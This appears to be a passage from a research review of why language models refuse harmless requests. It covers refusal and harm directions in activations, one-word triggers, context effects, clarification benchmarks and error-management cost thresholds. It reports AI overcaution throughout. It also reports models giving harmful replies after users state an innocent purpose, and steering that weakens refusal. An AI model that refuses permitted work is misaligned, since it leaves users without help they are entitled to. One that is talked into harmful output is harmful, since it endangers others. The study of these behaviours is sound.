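Blind refusal is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that models refuse by shallow rules. A refusal trigger is usually a harmless detail, like a filing cabinet, that happened to appear in harmful requests. Blindly refused requests share a much more abstract feature, which is that the user wants to get around a rule. A model has to understand a request to some extent before it can respond to that. If this feature is still a cue, it is one about meaning, and the refusals could come from accidental overgeneralization or from developers who prefer their models to stay out of such disputes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

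GPT-5.4 helped in 9.9% of the bad-rule cases when it answered directly and in 9.7% when it reasoned first. If the refusals came from a hasty first reaction, reasoning first might have raised that rate.

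## Do models refuse requests that they can tell are harmless?

People who refuse juice that a sterilized cockroach has touched can usually explain that the cockroach was sterile. A model that refuses a harmless request could likewise have the information it needs and not use it, or it could have mistaken the request for a harmful one. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because both end in the same apology. Developers would need to know which one occurred, since a mistaken judgment calls for more or better safety training data, while a sound judgment that goes unused calls for fixing how the model gets from its judgment to its reply.

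### Looking for a judgment inside the model

To find out whether a model can tell that a request is harmless, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for each piece of text. Each layer of a small model may produce about 4,000 numbers per piece, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. Requests that the model processes similarly have points close together.

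Subtracting the average point of one group of requests from the average point of another gives a direction. For refusal, the calculation is

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over a group. Researchers can then add some multiple of $r$ to the activations for a new request, which they call steering. If the model begins to refuse requests that it used to answer, the direction probably helps to cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

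Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured models' internal activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the very end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that hand the turn to the model. At each point, they checked whether the activations for requests the models had mishandled were closer to those for harmful requests the models had refused or to those for harmless requests they had answered.

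Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of requests at two points in the prompt. At the end of the instruction, harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were closer to the harmless requests it answered. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to the harmful requests it refused. Only formatting markers separate the two points, so the model received no new information about the request. Harmful requests that the model answered shifted the other way, from near the refused harmful requests to near the answered harmless ones.

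Zhao and colleagues also used the readings at the end of the instruction to calculate a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not.

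The cake example is weak evidence because "No" is both the right answer and a typical word of refusal. A direction that only made the model more likely to produce words like "No" would give the same result even if the model's judgment stayed the same. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether such a "No" should count as a refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting refusal words, and they left open whether models represent the idea of declining. In their other, more informative example, the model answered "Certainly" when asked about a request to make a bomb, and steering along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that made requests seem more harmful would be unlikely to have that effect.

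### Harm or the vocabulary of harm?

Activations can also mislead researchers, because the harmful and harmless requests in a particular collection may differ in ways that have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well.

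Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests correctly. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as harmful, including the one about killing a Python process.

These probes were trained on harmful and ordinary requests, but not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, included such lookalikes in the training and tested their probe on harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording and sentence structure. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier limited to surface features scored 0.54, and the probe scored 0.99. The probe's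 score fell to 0.78 on the hardest category of XSTest, which they had kept out of the training entirely.

So the activations do contain information about harm beyond vocabulary, although a badly trained probe will miss it. Zhao and colleagues' result is also less likely than most to reflect only vocabulary, because the harmless requests that a model refuses are presumably the ones that sound most alarming. If vocabulary alone had determined their groups, those requests should have been grouped with the harmful ones from the start.

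A model may still be quite unsure about a request that falls closer to the harmless group. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that refused harmless requests lie nearer to the learned refusal triggers than answered ones do. Both findings could hold if the refused requests are on the harmless side but close to the border. The model would then be more like someone who thinks the cockroach is probably sterile than someone who knows it is.

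Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a safeguard called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group it falls into at the end of the instruction, regardless of whether the model then refuses. They report that it was particularly good at recognising wrongly refused requests as harmless. This is some evidence that the earlier signal is clear enough to correct mistaken refusals, at least in the older open models they tested.

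### One refusal direction or several?

Andy Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). When they added it to a model's activations, the model refused harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. A model steered this way may apologise and decline to explain how to make a cake.

The title's "single direction" turned out to be too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Six kinds concerned safety, hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model could not carry out, or that treated it as human. One came from XSTest's harmless questions. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6,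 and some pairs were almost at right angles.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model was right exactly half the time. With Google's Gemma 2, steering along each direction raised refusal to at least 92% on both halves. Across all three models, overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Steering made the models refuse more often without making them much better at choosing what to refuse.

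The style of the refusal did change. Directions from requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not human, and directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to a small core of internal features that all 11 kinds of refusal share, along with many more specialised ones. But some of the similarity may come from steering so hard, because at these strengths the models were close to refusing nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ.

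Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied mistaken refusals in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* by giving Llama 3.1 harmless tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas. In the model's representations, the direction for these mistaken refusals varied from task to task and had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 to the direction for correct refusals. The representations of refused tasks were scattered among those of answered requests of the same kind, rather than clustered near those of harmful requests.

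This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding, but it doesn't independently prove that the model recognizes these requests as harmless. Translation requests share a template, and activations cluster by task very early in the network, so a refused translation's activations would probably be close to those of other translations even if the model judged the request harmful. The sample was also small, with 48 mistaken refusals from only two of the tasks.

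Weakening the general refusal direction cut mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A correction specific to each task removed all the mistaken refusals, but it still cut correct ones from 65% to 30%.

### What the decision to refuse depends on

Even if harm and refusal are separate in a model, they must be linked somehow, because models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines the link in a multilingual model. Harm became detectable in the middle layers and looked much the same in English and in several Indian languages. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and most of it occurred in later layers. The model could therefore detect harm about equally well in each language but refuse at different rates.

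In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examines how much of a model's moral understanding affects its decision to refuse. The main experiment used the open model OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of matched requests. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activations on one request into its processing of the other, and measured how much this changed the model's refusals and its moral judgments.

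Copying more of the moral information kept increasing the effect on the model's judgments of right and wrong, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at the level of a single harm signal. So the decision to refuse depended on something like "this sounds harmful", and little on the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information, and the experiment doesn't establish what it was.

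The training history supports the same conclusion. OLMo-3's moral representations formed during its first training on ordinary text and survived safety training with one adjustment. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent before safety training, so it was mostly new. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' account of how refusals spread, since a new response can still follow similarities that the model learned earlier.

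A narrow harm signal might also explain blind refusal, in which models discuss whether a rule is legitimate and then decline to help anyway. But this explanation is speculative because it extends a test on a small open model to commercial models, and the pattern did not hold even across the open models. Llama's refusals drew on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before replying, refusals depended on harm, but the reasoning could also lead the model to refuse or to comply. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, also found that refusal in such a model depends on both the written reasoning and the activations.

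### One alarming word

The word-level study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest equivalent for models of the cyanide-label experiment. It tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, each with at most 27 billion parameters. On a set of harmful requests that the models had often answered, adding one unrelated harm-related word raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points. Refusing more of those requests is arguably an improvement, even if for a bad reason, so the tests on harmless requests are the relevant ones for over-refusal.

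To compare words, Zhang and colleagues first calculated a direction of their own. They took 96 requests and 24 pairs of words, each an alarming word with a neutral partner, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They added each word to the end of each request, then subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the alarming one:

$$D_{pw} = h^{\text{alarming}}_{pw} - h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw}$$

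Here $p$ is the request and $w$ the pair of words. Averaging $D$ over all combinations cancels effects specific to a request or a word and leaves the shift that alarming words have in common. For 21 of the 24 words, the word's own average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 to this common shift. Adding half of the common shift to the activations for 256 ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal by about 6 points.

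They then added 71,583 words, one at a time, to the end of 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. The rankings from two halves of the 48 requests had a correlation of 0.95. The other seven models' rankings agreed only moderately with Qwen's, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

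The ranking also predicted how often models refused. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 words from across the ranking and added them to new requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Half of these requests were harmless. The model's refusal rate rose steadily with the added word's rank, with a correlation of 0.92. In the other models, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

However, a word's effect varied with the requests used in the scan. Repeating the scan with 40 harmless requests that the model almost never refuses produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.32 with the first. "Shoot" ranked above 91% of words in the first scan and above 25% in the second. Some innocent words, such as "phytoplankton", ranked high only in the second scan and had no effect on refusal.

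The word "kill" moved the activations most in both the safe and the unsafe XSTest questions, yet the activations separated the two sets almost perfectly, with scores from 0.94 to 0.998. A rule of refusing whenever "kill" appears could not separate them. The network's later layers produced most of the shift, after it had processed the word, which suggests that the word's effect depends on how the model interprets the whole request.

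Two kinds of test measured how much a word matters to refusals of harmless requests.

| Change to a harmless request | Models | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add one of the ten most feared words to a request that the model almost never refuses | Qwen3.5-4B | Up 37 points, compared with neutral words |
| Replace one word with a synonym in a request that the model refuses | All eight | Down 3 to 28 points |
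| The same, counting only replacements that two independent judges accepted as the same request | All eight | Down 2 to 16 points |

The first test used only 20 requests, but the effect was large. Depending on the word, the model refused between about 26% and 58% of the time, compared with 2% or less for all but one of the neutral words. Zhang and colleagues chose the ten words because they had the strongest effect on activations in the second scan, so the 37-point figure measures the effect of the worst words, not of an average alarming word.

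### Misreading the request, or refusing anyway?

Zhang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a fresh chat, to name the accidentally inserted word in a request. Where it named the word more than 90% of the time, the word still raised refusal by 19 to 33 points, depending on where it appeared. They conclude that the model "identifies the word that does not belong, and refuses anyway". This seems very similar to the behaviour of people who knew that the powder was sugar but still avoided the cup from the bottle labelled as cyanide.

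But the model learned from the question that a word was there by accident, and nothing in the original chat indicated this. Picking out an odd word when asked is different from noticing it while working on a reply. Being able to find the word also made little difference to refusals. Across all 321 requests, including those where the model could not reliably find the word, refusals rose by 18 to 32 points. The smallest Qwen model reliably named the word in only 11 of 130 requests, yet one unrelated word at the end still raised its refusals by 10 points.

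The refusals suggest a simpler explanation, that the models misread the requests. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten most feared words to harmless requests, in 98.6% of refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a gardening article and the request ends with the word "pornographic". A reader could easily take this as a request for a pornographic summary. A model that read it this way would refuse because it misunderstood the request, without knowing that the request was harmless.

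The two results come from different experiments, so together they don't show that the model knew a word was out of place and then treated it as part of the request. The naming test used requests from a harmful collection, while the 98.6% comes from 20 harmless requests, and nobody asked the model to find the odd word in those.

The 98.6% figure also doesn't establish that the models misread the requests. A refusal usually gives some reason, and the alarming word is the only one available in an otherwise harmless request, so a model might cite it even if it understood the request. Boyer suspected something similar of people who push a glass away and only afterwards explain their reluctance by bad magic. Zhang and colleagues also switched off written reasoning in the Qwen models, which might have shown how they understood the requests.

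In the cyanide experiment, the experimenter told people that both bottles held only sugar, but the word study had no equivalent step. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by adding the alarming word and then telling it that the word was a typing error. If refusals then returned to their normal rate, misreading would be the better explanation. If many persisted, the model would be behaving much like the people in the experiment.

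Misreading an intruding word can't explain the synonym results, because the replaced word was an ordinary part of the request. But some of the replacements may not have been synonyms. A language model that had no part in writing them judged that 61% kept the meaning of the request, and a second judge accepted 79%. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the replacements that both judges accepted, the largest effect fell from 28 points to 16. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusal by no more than 4 points in either direction.

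In some of these models, refusal rates for two wordings of the same harmless request can differ by as much as 16 points. The alarming wording might lead the model to represent the request as harmful, or it might trigger refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues' method could distinguish these cases by checking whether the model's internal representations of the two wordings already differ at the end of the instruction or only just before it replies.

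## Does a suspect request or context taint what follows it in a conversation?

A person may refuse juice even after a cockroach has been removed from it, but an alarming message usually stays in a language model's context, the text the model works from. The nearest equivalent to contact occurs when a harmless request shares a context with something bad.

The bad material could affect later replies in two ways. A model might refuse a harmless request or answer it less fully, much as people reject the juice. It might also answer willingly but more darkly than usual, for example by choosing a crueller action or more sinister characters.

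Any earlier text can change a reply, so researchers need to compare a bad context with a harmless one to find either effect. Jordan found that asking a harmless question first lowered compliance with the next request in all nine production models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. A drop in compliance after a refusal therefore does not by itself show taint.

### Harmless questions beside harmful passages

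Many chatbots answer questions using a search program that finds relevant passages and pastes them into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program can easily put a harmful passage next to a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built 2,970 prompts, each with three, five or seven passages, to study such cases. In one, a question about how to evaluate chest pain comes with two ordinary medical passages and a third that offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

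The study tested two small open models on 495 of its prompts. Llama 3.1 refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and an older Qwen model refused only 4.7%. For Llama, harmless passages made little difference, but a mixture of harmful and harmless passages could double the refusal rate. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern added 20–25%. Refusals therefore increased with the amount of harmful text, whereas contagion beliefs in people show dose insensitivity.

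Some of these refusals may have been correct. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the passages, and when most of the passages are harmful, the answer to a harmless question may not be in any of them. The language model that graded the replies was supposed to count "cannot" as a refusal only when it meant "will not", but the two are easy to confuse. The search program also chose passages similar to the question, so the experiment does not show whether the models refused a question because it appeared next to harmful text or because it resembled that text.

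Long conversations can produce a similar false impression of taint. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 scenarios that make alarming prompts harmless, with 20 prompts for each. In one, a student of German wants translations of sentences such as "How can I buy weapons on the dark web?" DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of prompts early in the conversation and 56% over all 20 turns.

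Yuan and colleagues think that the replies drifted away from the scenario and that each departure made the next more likely. But by their description, the models' input included the scenario only on the first turn and at most the last four replies after that, so the text that made the prompts harmless was gone by the end. When Yuan and colleagues removed the earlier replies too, the models generally gave full answers to fewer prompts, so the earlier conversation seems to have helped more than it hurt.

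### Explaining an innocent purpose

If an alarming request tainted the rest of a conversation, a user would struggle to get a good answer even after clearing up the misunderstanding. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users try to clear it up. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, has 398 queries that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, which the user does not mention at first. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media without initially saying that it is for a marketing course.

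A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. Each conversation followed a fixed sequence built from seven kinds of message. Three kinds clarified the user's purpose by explaining it, asking again in a way that made it obvious, or moving to a related question. The other four were complaints about the reply, rewordings of the request that added nothing, stalling ("Hmm") and neutral acknowledgments ("I see, okay"). Two thirds of the conversations included at least one clarification.

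For each query, Zheng and colleagues also wrote a checklist of harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose. The checklists averaged about 18 items. A model's score is the share of items it covered at any point in the conversation. Another language model rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the rating of its most harmful reply.

Across 14 models, the first reply met 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's real need. When the user stated the purpose in the first message, the range was about 25% to 72%. When the user clarified over several turns, it was 37.0% to 75.2%, compared with 15.3% to 49.6% over several turns without clarification. The table covers six of the models. Its last column shows how many conversations contained a reply rated 4 or higher, which Zheng and colleagues count as harmful.

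| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at once | Clarified over several turns | Several turns, no clarification | Conversations with a harmful reply: first turn → after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
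| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% → 22.4% |

Some of the caution in the first replies was reasonable. A bare request for help with impersonation doesn't mention the marketing course, so a model may be right to hold back until the user does. The checklist also covers information for a purpose the user hasn't yet mentioned, so a low score on the first reply doesn't necessarily mean the model refused.

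Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist after gradual clarification than when the user stated the purpose at once. Zheng and colleagues infer that accumulated conversation can work better than explaining everything upfront. But the gradual conversations included several replies rather than one, which gave the models more room to cover the checklist. The safer conclusion is that a suspicious start did no obvious lasting damage.

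Conversations that began with an outright refusal support this. Their scores stayed low without clarification, but when the user clarified, their scores recovered more than those of conversations that began with a partial answer. In a statistical model that controlled for the first reply's score, each additional clarifying message added 10.3 points to the final score.

An explanation seems to reduce a model's reluctance more than washing a murderer's sweater reduces people's reluctance to wear it. The comparison is inexact because an explanation changes what the request was for, whereas washing does not change who wore the sweater. Zheng and colleagues also did not test a condition in which the user asked only the innocent version of the question, so their design could not have detected any reluctance that remained after the explanation.

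Explaining the purpose of a request was much more useful than protesting. Replies to an explanation covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply, and replies to a clearer request covered 14.9 points more. Replies to messages that only complained or reworded the request covered 7.1 points less. Stalling and neutral acknowledgment did worst, at about 15 and 16 points below average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models treat a user who pauses to think as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that a message like "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so it is unlikely to prompt new information.

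### The safety cost of recovery

Every model gave harmful replies more often when users clarified their purpose. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose by only 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by 55.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. It rose by 19.1 points for GPT-5-mini, which ended up almost as useful as Qwen3-Next, covering 74.8% of the checklist. So a model can recover most of its usefulness without becoming as unsafe as Qwen3-Next did.

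These increases partly reflect the length of the conversations, because the worst of several replies will usually be worse than a single reply. Qwen3-Next's average harm rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 3.9 when the user gave an innocent explanation and to 3.3 when the user gave none, so most of the increase did not depend on the explanation. GPT-5.4's rating rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with an explanation and to 2.1 without one.

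Conversations that began with a refusal ended with about the same harm ratings as those that began with a helpful answer. Caution can also fade after a perfectly safe first reply, as it did in 61.4% of such medical conversations in *TAF-MED* (2026). A single harmless exchange has much less effect, at least on the model's internal refusal signal. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), the share of harmful requests that activated this signal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5% when a related harmless question and answer came first.

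### When earlier contact really matters

A model should sometimes treat a thing as contaminated. If a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks for help with a cold tomato dish on the same board, the model should account for the chicken even if the board now looks empty. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 195 everyday conversations of this sort, most with photographs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol handled the danger safely in about 92% to 93% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 55%, and one small Qwen model in 2.9%. The weaker models ignored contact that mattered, which is the opposite of the mistake a contagion belief produces.

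To check whether models were responding to the danger itself, Deng and colleagues took 60 of the cases and edited one earlier message in each, leaving the final request unchanged. In one pair, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high.

| Model | Went ahead when the danger was present | Went ahead when the danger was absent |
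|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

The models were therefore responding to facts in the conversation rather than to any mention of a low garage. In 15% to 29% of the safe versions they still did not go straight ahead, perhaps because they were too cautious or because they asked a sensible question first. The garage example is also a limited test of whether taint is permanent, because in the safe version the vehicle was never too tall. In a harder test, the user would mention the tall vehicle and then say they had swapped it for a lower one.

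### Do dark surroundings darken the answers?

Context can make an answer worse most directly by supplying the harmful content. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), models gave unsafe answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer, and least often when the documents were safe and irrelevant. This result is poor evidence of taint, because a model that repeats a dangerous document is using its content. Researchers looking for taint need context that gives the model nothing useful for the task.

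In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) tested this with numbers. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on insecure code could lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but that putting up to 256 examples of the code in the prompt did not. Abram suspected that more capable models might react to examples in the prompt, and asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party.

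Before the question, the prompt gave five examples in which someone had to think of a number and gave one. In one version, all five numbers were extremist codes, such as 88 for "Heil Hitler". Other versions used emergency numbers, lucky numbers such as 7 and 777, arbitrary numbers, or nonsense words. Abram ran each version 100 times and counted how many guests were authoritarian rulers, Nazis or other dark figures.

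Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, chose much the same guests regardless of the numbers. Sonnet 4.6 shifted most, and a few of its guest lists after the extremist codes contained only Nazi leaders. Opus 4.6 also chose darker guests, but its shift was two to four times smaller than Sonnet's, and it never produced a list of Nazi leaders.

Abram concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they have learned what the numbers mean. That would explain why Haiku was unaffected but not why Opus, the most capable of the three, shifted less than Sonnet. Abram suggests that Opus may have recognised the examples as irrelevant, or that its safeguards may have kept out the worst guests.

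The versions without bad associations make taint a less convincing explanation. Sonnet's choice of dinner guests became darker after every set of examples, even the lucky numbers. After the nonsense words, about 40% of its replies were more nonsense instead of a dinner party. Examples of any kind disturbed its answers, and the extremist codes disturbed them more.

Abram also mixed arbitrary, lucky and bad numbers in one prompt, and the guests still became darker. Abram takes this as a sign that bad associations outweigh good ones. This is similar to how a spoonful of tar spoils a barrel of honey. But if lucky numbers alone also made the guests darker, there may have been no good influence to outweigh.

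The numbers were also more relevant than they look, because the prompt presented them as examples of how to answer. Someone who answers 14, 88 and 1488 when asked to think of a number is probably a neo-Nazi, and a model that continues in the same manner might well choose a neo-Nazi's dinner guests. That would be a reasonable guess at how such a person would answer, though a terrible way to help a user.

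### Unpleasant stories before moral questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used material without hidden meanings of this kind. They collected 30 short stories and 30 photographs, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out anything that might excuse bad behaviour, such as a death in the family.

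They then put each story before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and measured how likely the model was to follow ordinary moral rules. When the right choice was clear, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 points on average for Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters.

Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability for Llama. Across the four models, unpleasant stories lowered it by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral stories did. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from putting an irrelevant story before the question, whatever the story's mood.

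The results for Qwen3 are better evidence that the unpleasantness itself matters. Shaw and colleagues asked the models whether 500 everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong. For Qwen3, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no story and more than 15 points compared with a neutral one.

The effects were smaller with longer questions and with pictures. On 250 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, verdicts that everyone was at fault rose by at most 7.1 points, or about 4.5 points compared with neutral stories. Unpleasant photographs changed moral choices by less than 2 points on average. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, showed no significant change in its judgments of other people.

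Shaw and colleagues compare their results with studies in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls, or less approving of gay marriage after exposure to something disgusting. The evidence from people is weak, since Landy and Goodwin estimated that disgust from an unrelated source has almost no effect on moral judgments. If both results are right, some small models are more affected by a bad smell in a story than people are by a real one. Shaw and colleagues did not vary the number of stories, so it is unknown whether two stories with bad smells would have more effect than one.

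Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning first made the effect smaller but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3 reasoned that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the user's decision. It used the story to predict what a person in that mood would do, but the question was meant to reveal which action Qwen3 itself would choose.

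## When is it worth avoiding too much?

A policy that produces many false alarms can still be the best one available. Most people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because a less sensitive one might not go off during a fire.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences, such as panic, coughing and vomiting. These usually do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against, so even a healthy body will often set them off when there is no danger. Error management theory is the same argument applied to the mind. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) proposes that when one kind of error was repeatedly more harmful to our ancestors than the other, natural selection favoured people who leaned towards the less harmful one. For example, mistaking a snake for a stick can be fatal, while the opposite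 mistake only wastes a jump.

### The threshold

Suppose that a thing has a probability $p$ of being harmful, that a false alarm costs $F$, and that a miss costs $M$. Avoiding the thing is a waste only if it is harmless, so avoiding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Accepting it does damage only if it is harmful, so accepting it has an expected cost of $pM$. Avoiding is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

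$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, people should avoid only what is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad, they should avoid anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of harm.

Nesse writes the rule as $p > C_R/C_D$, where $C_R$ is the cost of responding and $C_D$ is the cost of meeting the danger unprotected. If running from a possible lion uses 100 calories and an attack would cost 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse counts the cost of running even when the lion is real, so a miss costs only $C_D - C_R$ more than a correct response. Substituting $C_D - C_R$ for $M$ in the other formula gives his version, so the two agree.

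Haselton and Nettle express the threshold in terms of evidence, since a person in long grass sees a shape and not a probability. In the same notation, the person should treat the evidence $e$ as a sign of harm when

$$\frac{p(e \mid \text{harmful})}{p(e \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{F}{M} \times \frac{p(\text{harmless})}{p(\text{harmful})}$$

The left side measures how much better the evidence fits a snake than a stick. If there are nine sticks for every snake, and a missed snake is 50 times as bad as a wasted jump, the right side is 9/50, or 0.18. The person should then jump even at a shape that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce. The theory does not always favor caution, however. If a missed snake were no worse than a wasted jump, the right side would be 9, and the person should jump only if the evidence fits a snake more than nine times as well as a stick.

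### A worked example

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are harmful, and failing to avoid a harmful case is 100 times as bad as avoiding a harmless one. A simple cue, such as an insect in a glass or an alarming word in a request, appears in 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Someone who avoids everything with the cue avoids 9 harmful cases and 99 harmless ones, or 108 in all.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
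|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid nothing | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Avoid everything | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Avoid whatever has the cue | 99 | 1 | 199 |

Following the cue is easily the best of these policies, even though 11 of every 12 things it rules out are harmless.

Nesse's claim that with a 1% threshold, 99% of responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. The animal would also run from noises more likely to come from a lion, so fewer than 99% of its responses would be false alarms. In the worked example the threshold is also about 1%, but the average chance of harm in cases with the cue is 8.3%.

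Now suppose that a second check can tell for certain whether a case is harmful, and that each check adds a loss of $k$. Checking the 108 flagged cases removes all 99 false alarms and leaves the one miss, so the total loss is $108k + 100$. This is below 199, the total without the check, whenever $k$ is less than 99/108, or about 0.92. The check is therefore worthwhile unless its loss is nearly as large as that of a false alarm. Checking the other 892 cases as well would prevent the miss, but it would lower the total only if $k$ is below about 0.11, so the cue is most useful for choosing which cases to check.

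An unreliable check is much less useful. If it wrongly cleared 11% of the harmful cases that the cue had caught, the extra misses would add 99 to the average loss, as much as the check otherwise removes. The check would then be pointless even if it took no effort. A person who slightly distrusts an experimenter's assurance may be right to ignore it when a mistake would do great harm.

The same applies to language models. Having a model read a request twice takes little extra compute, but users can lie about their purposes, and in Zheng and colleagues' conversations every model gave harmful replies more often after the user had offered an innocent explanation. A developer can also make false alarms less harmful. Blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 go to an older model, so a user whose harmless question is blocked still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This justifies a lower threshold for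 blocking.

### Caution without uncertainty

Haselton and Nettle count the experiment with the bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide" among their examples of error management. But they also say that a bias cannot evolve without uncertainty, and the people in that experiment had watched the experimenter fill both bottles from the same box of sugar. So they had more or less made the second check already, and they still preferred the other bottle.

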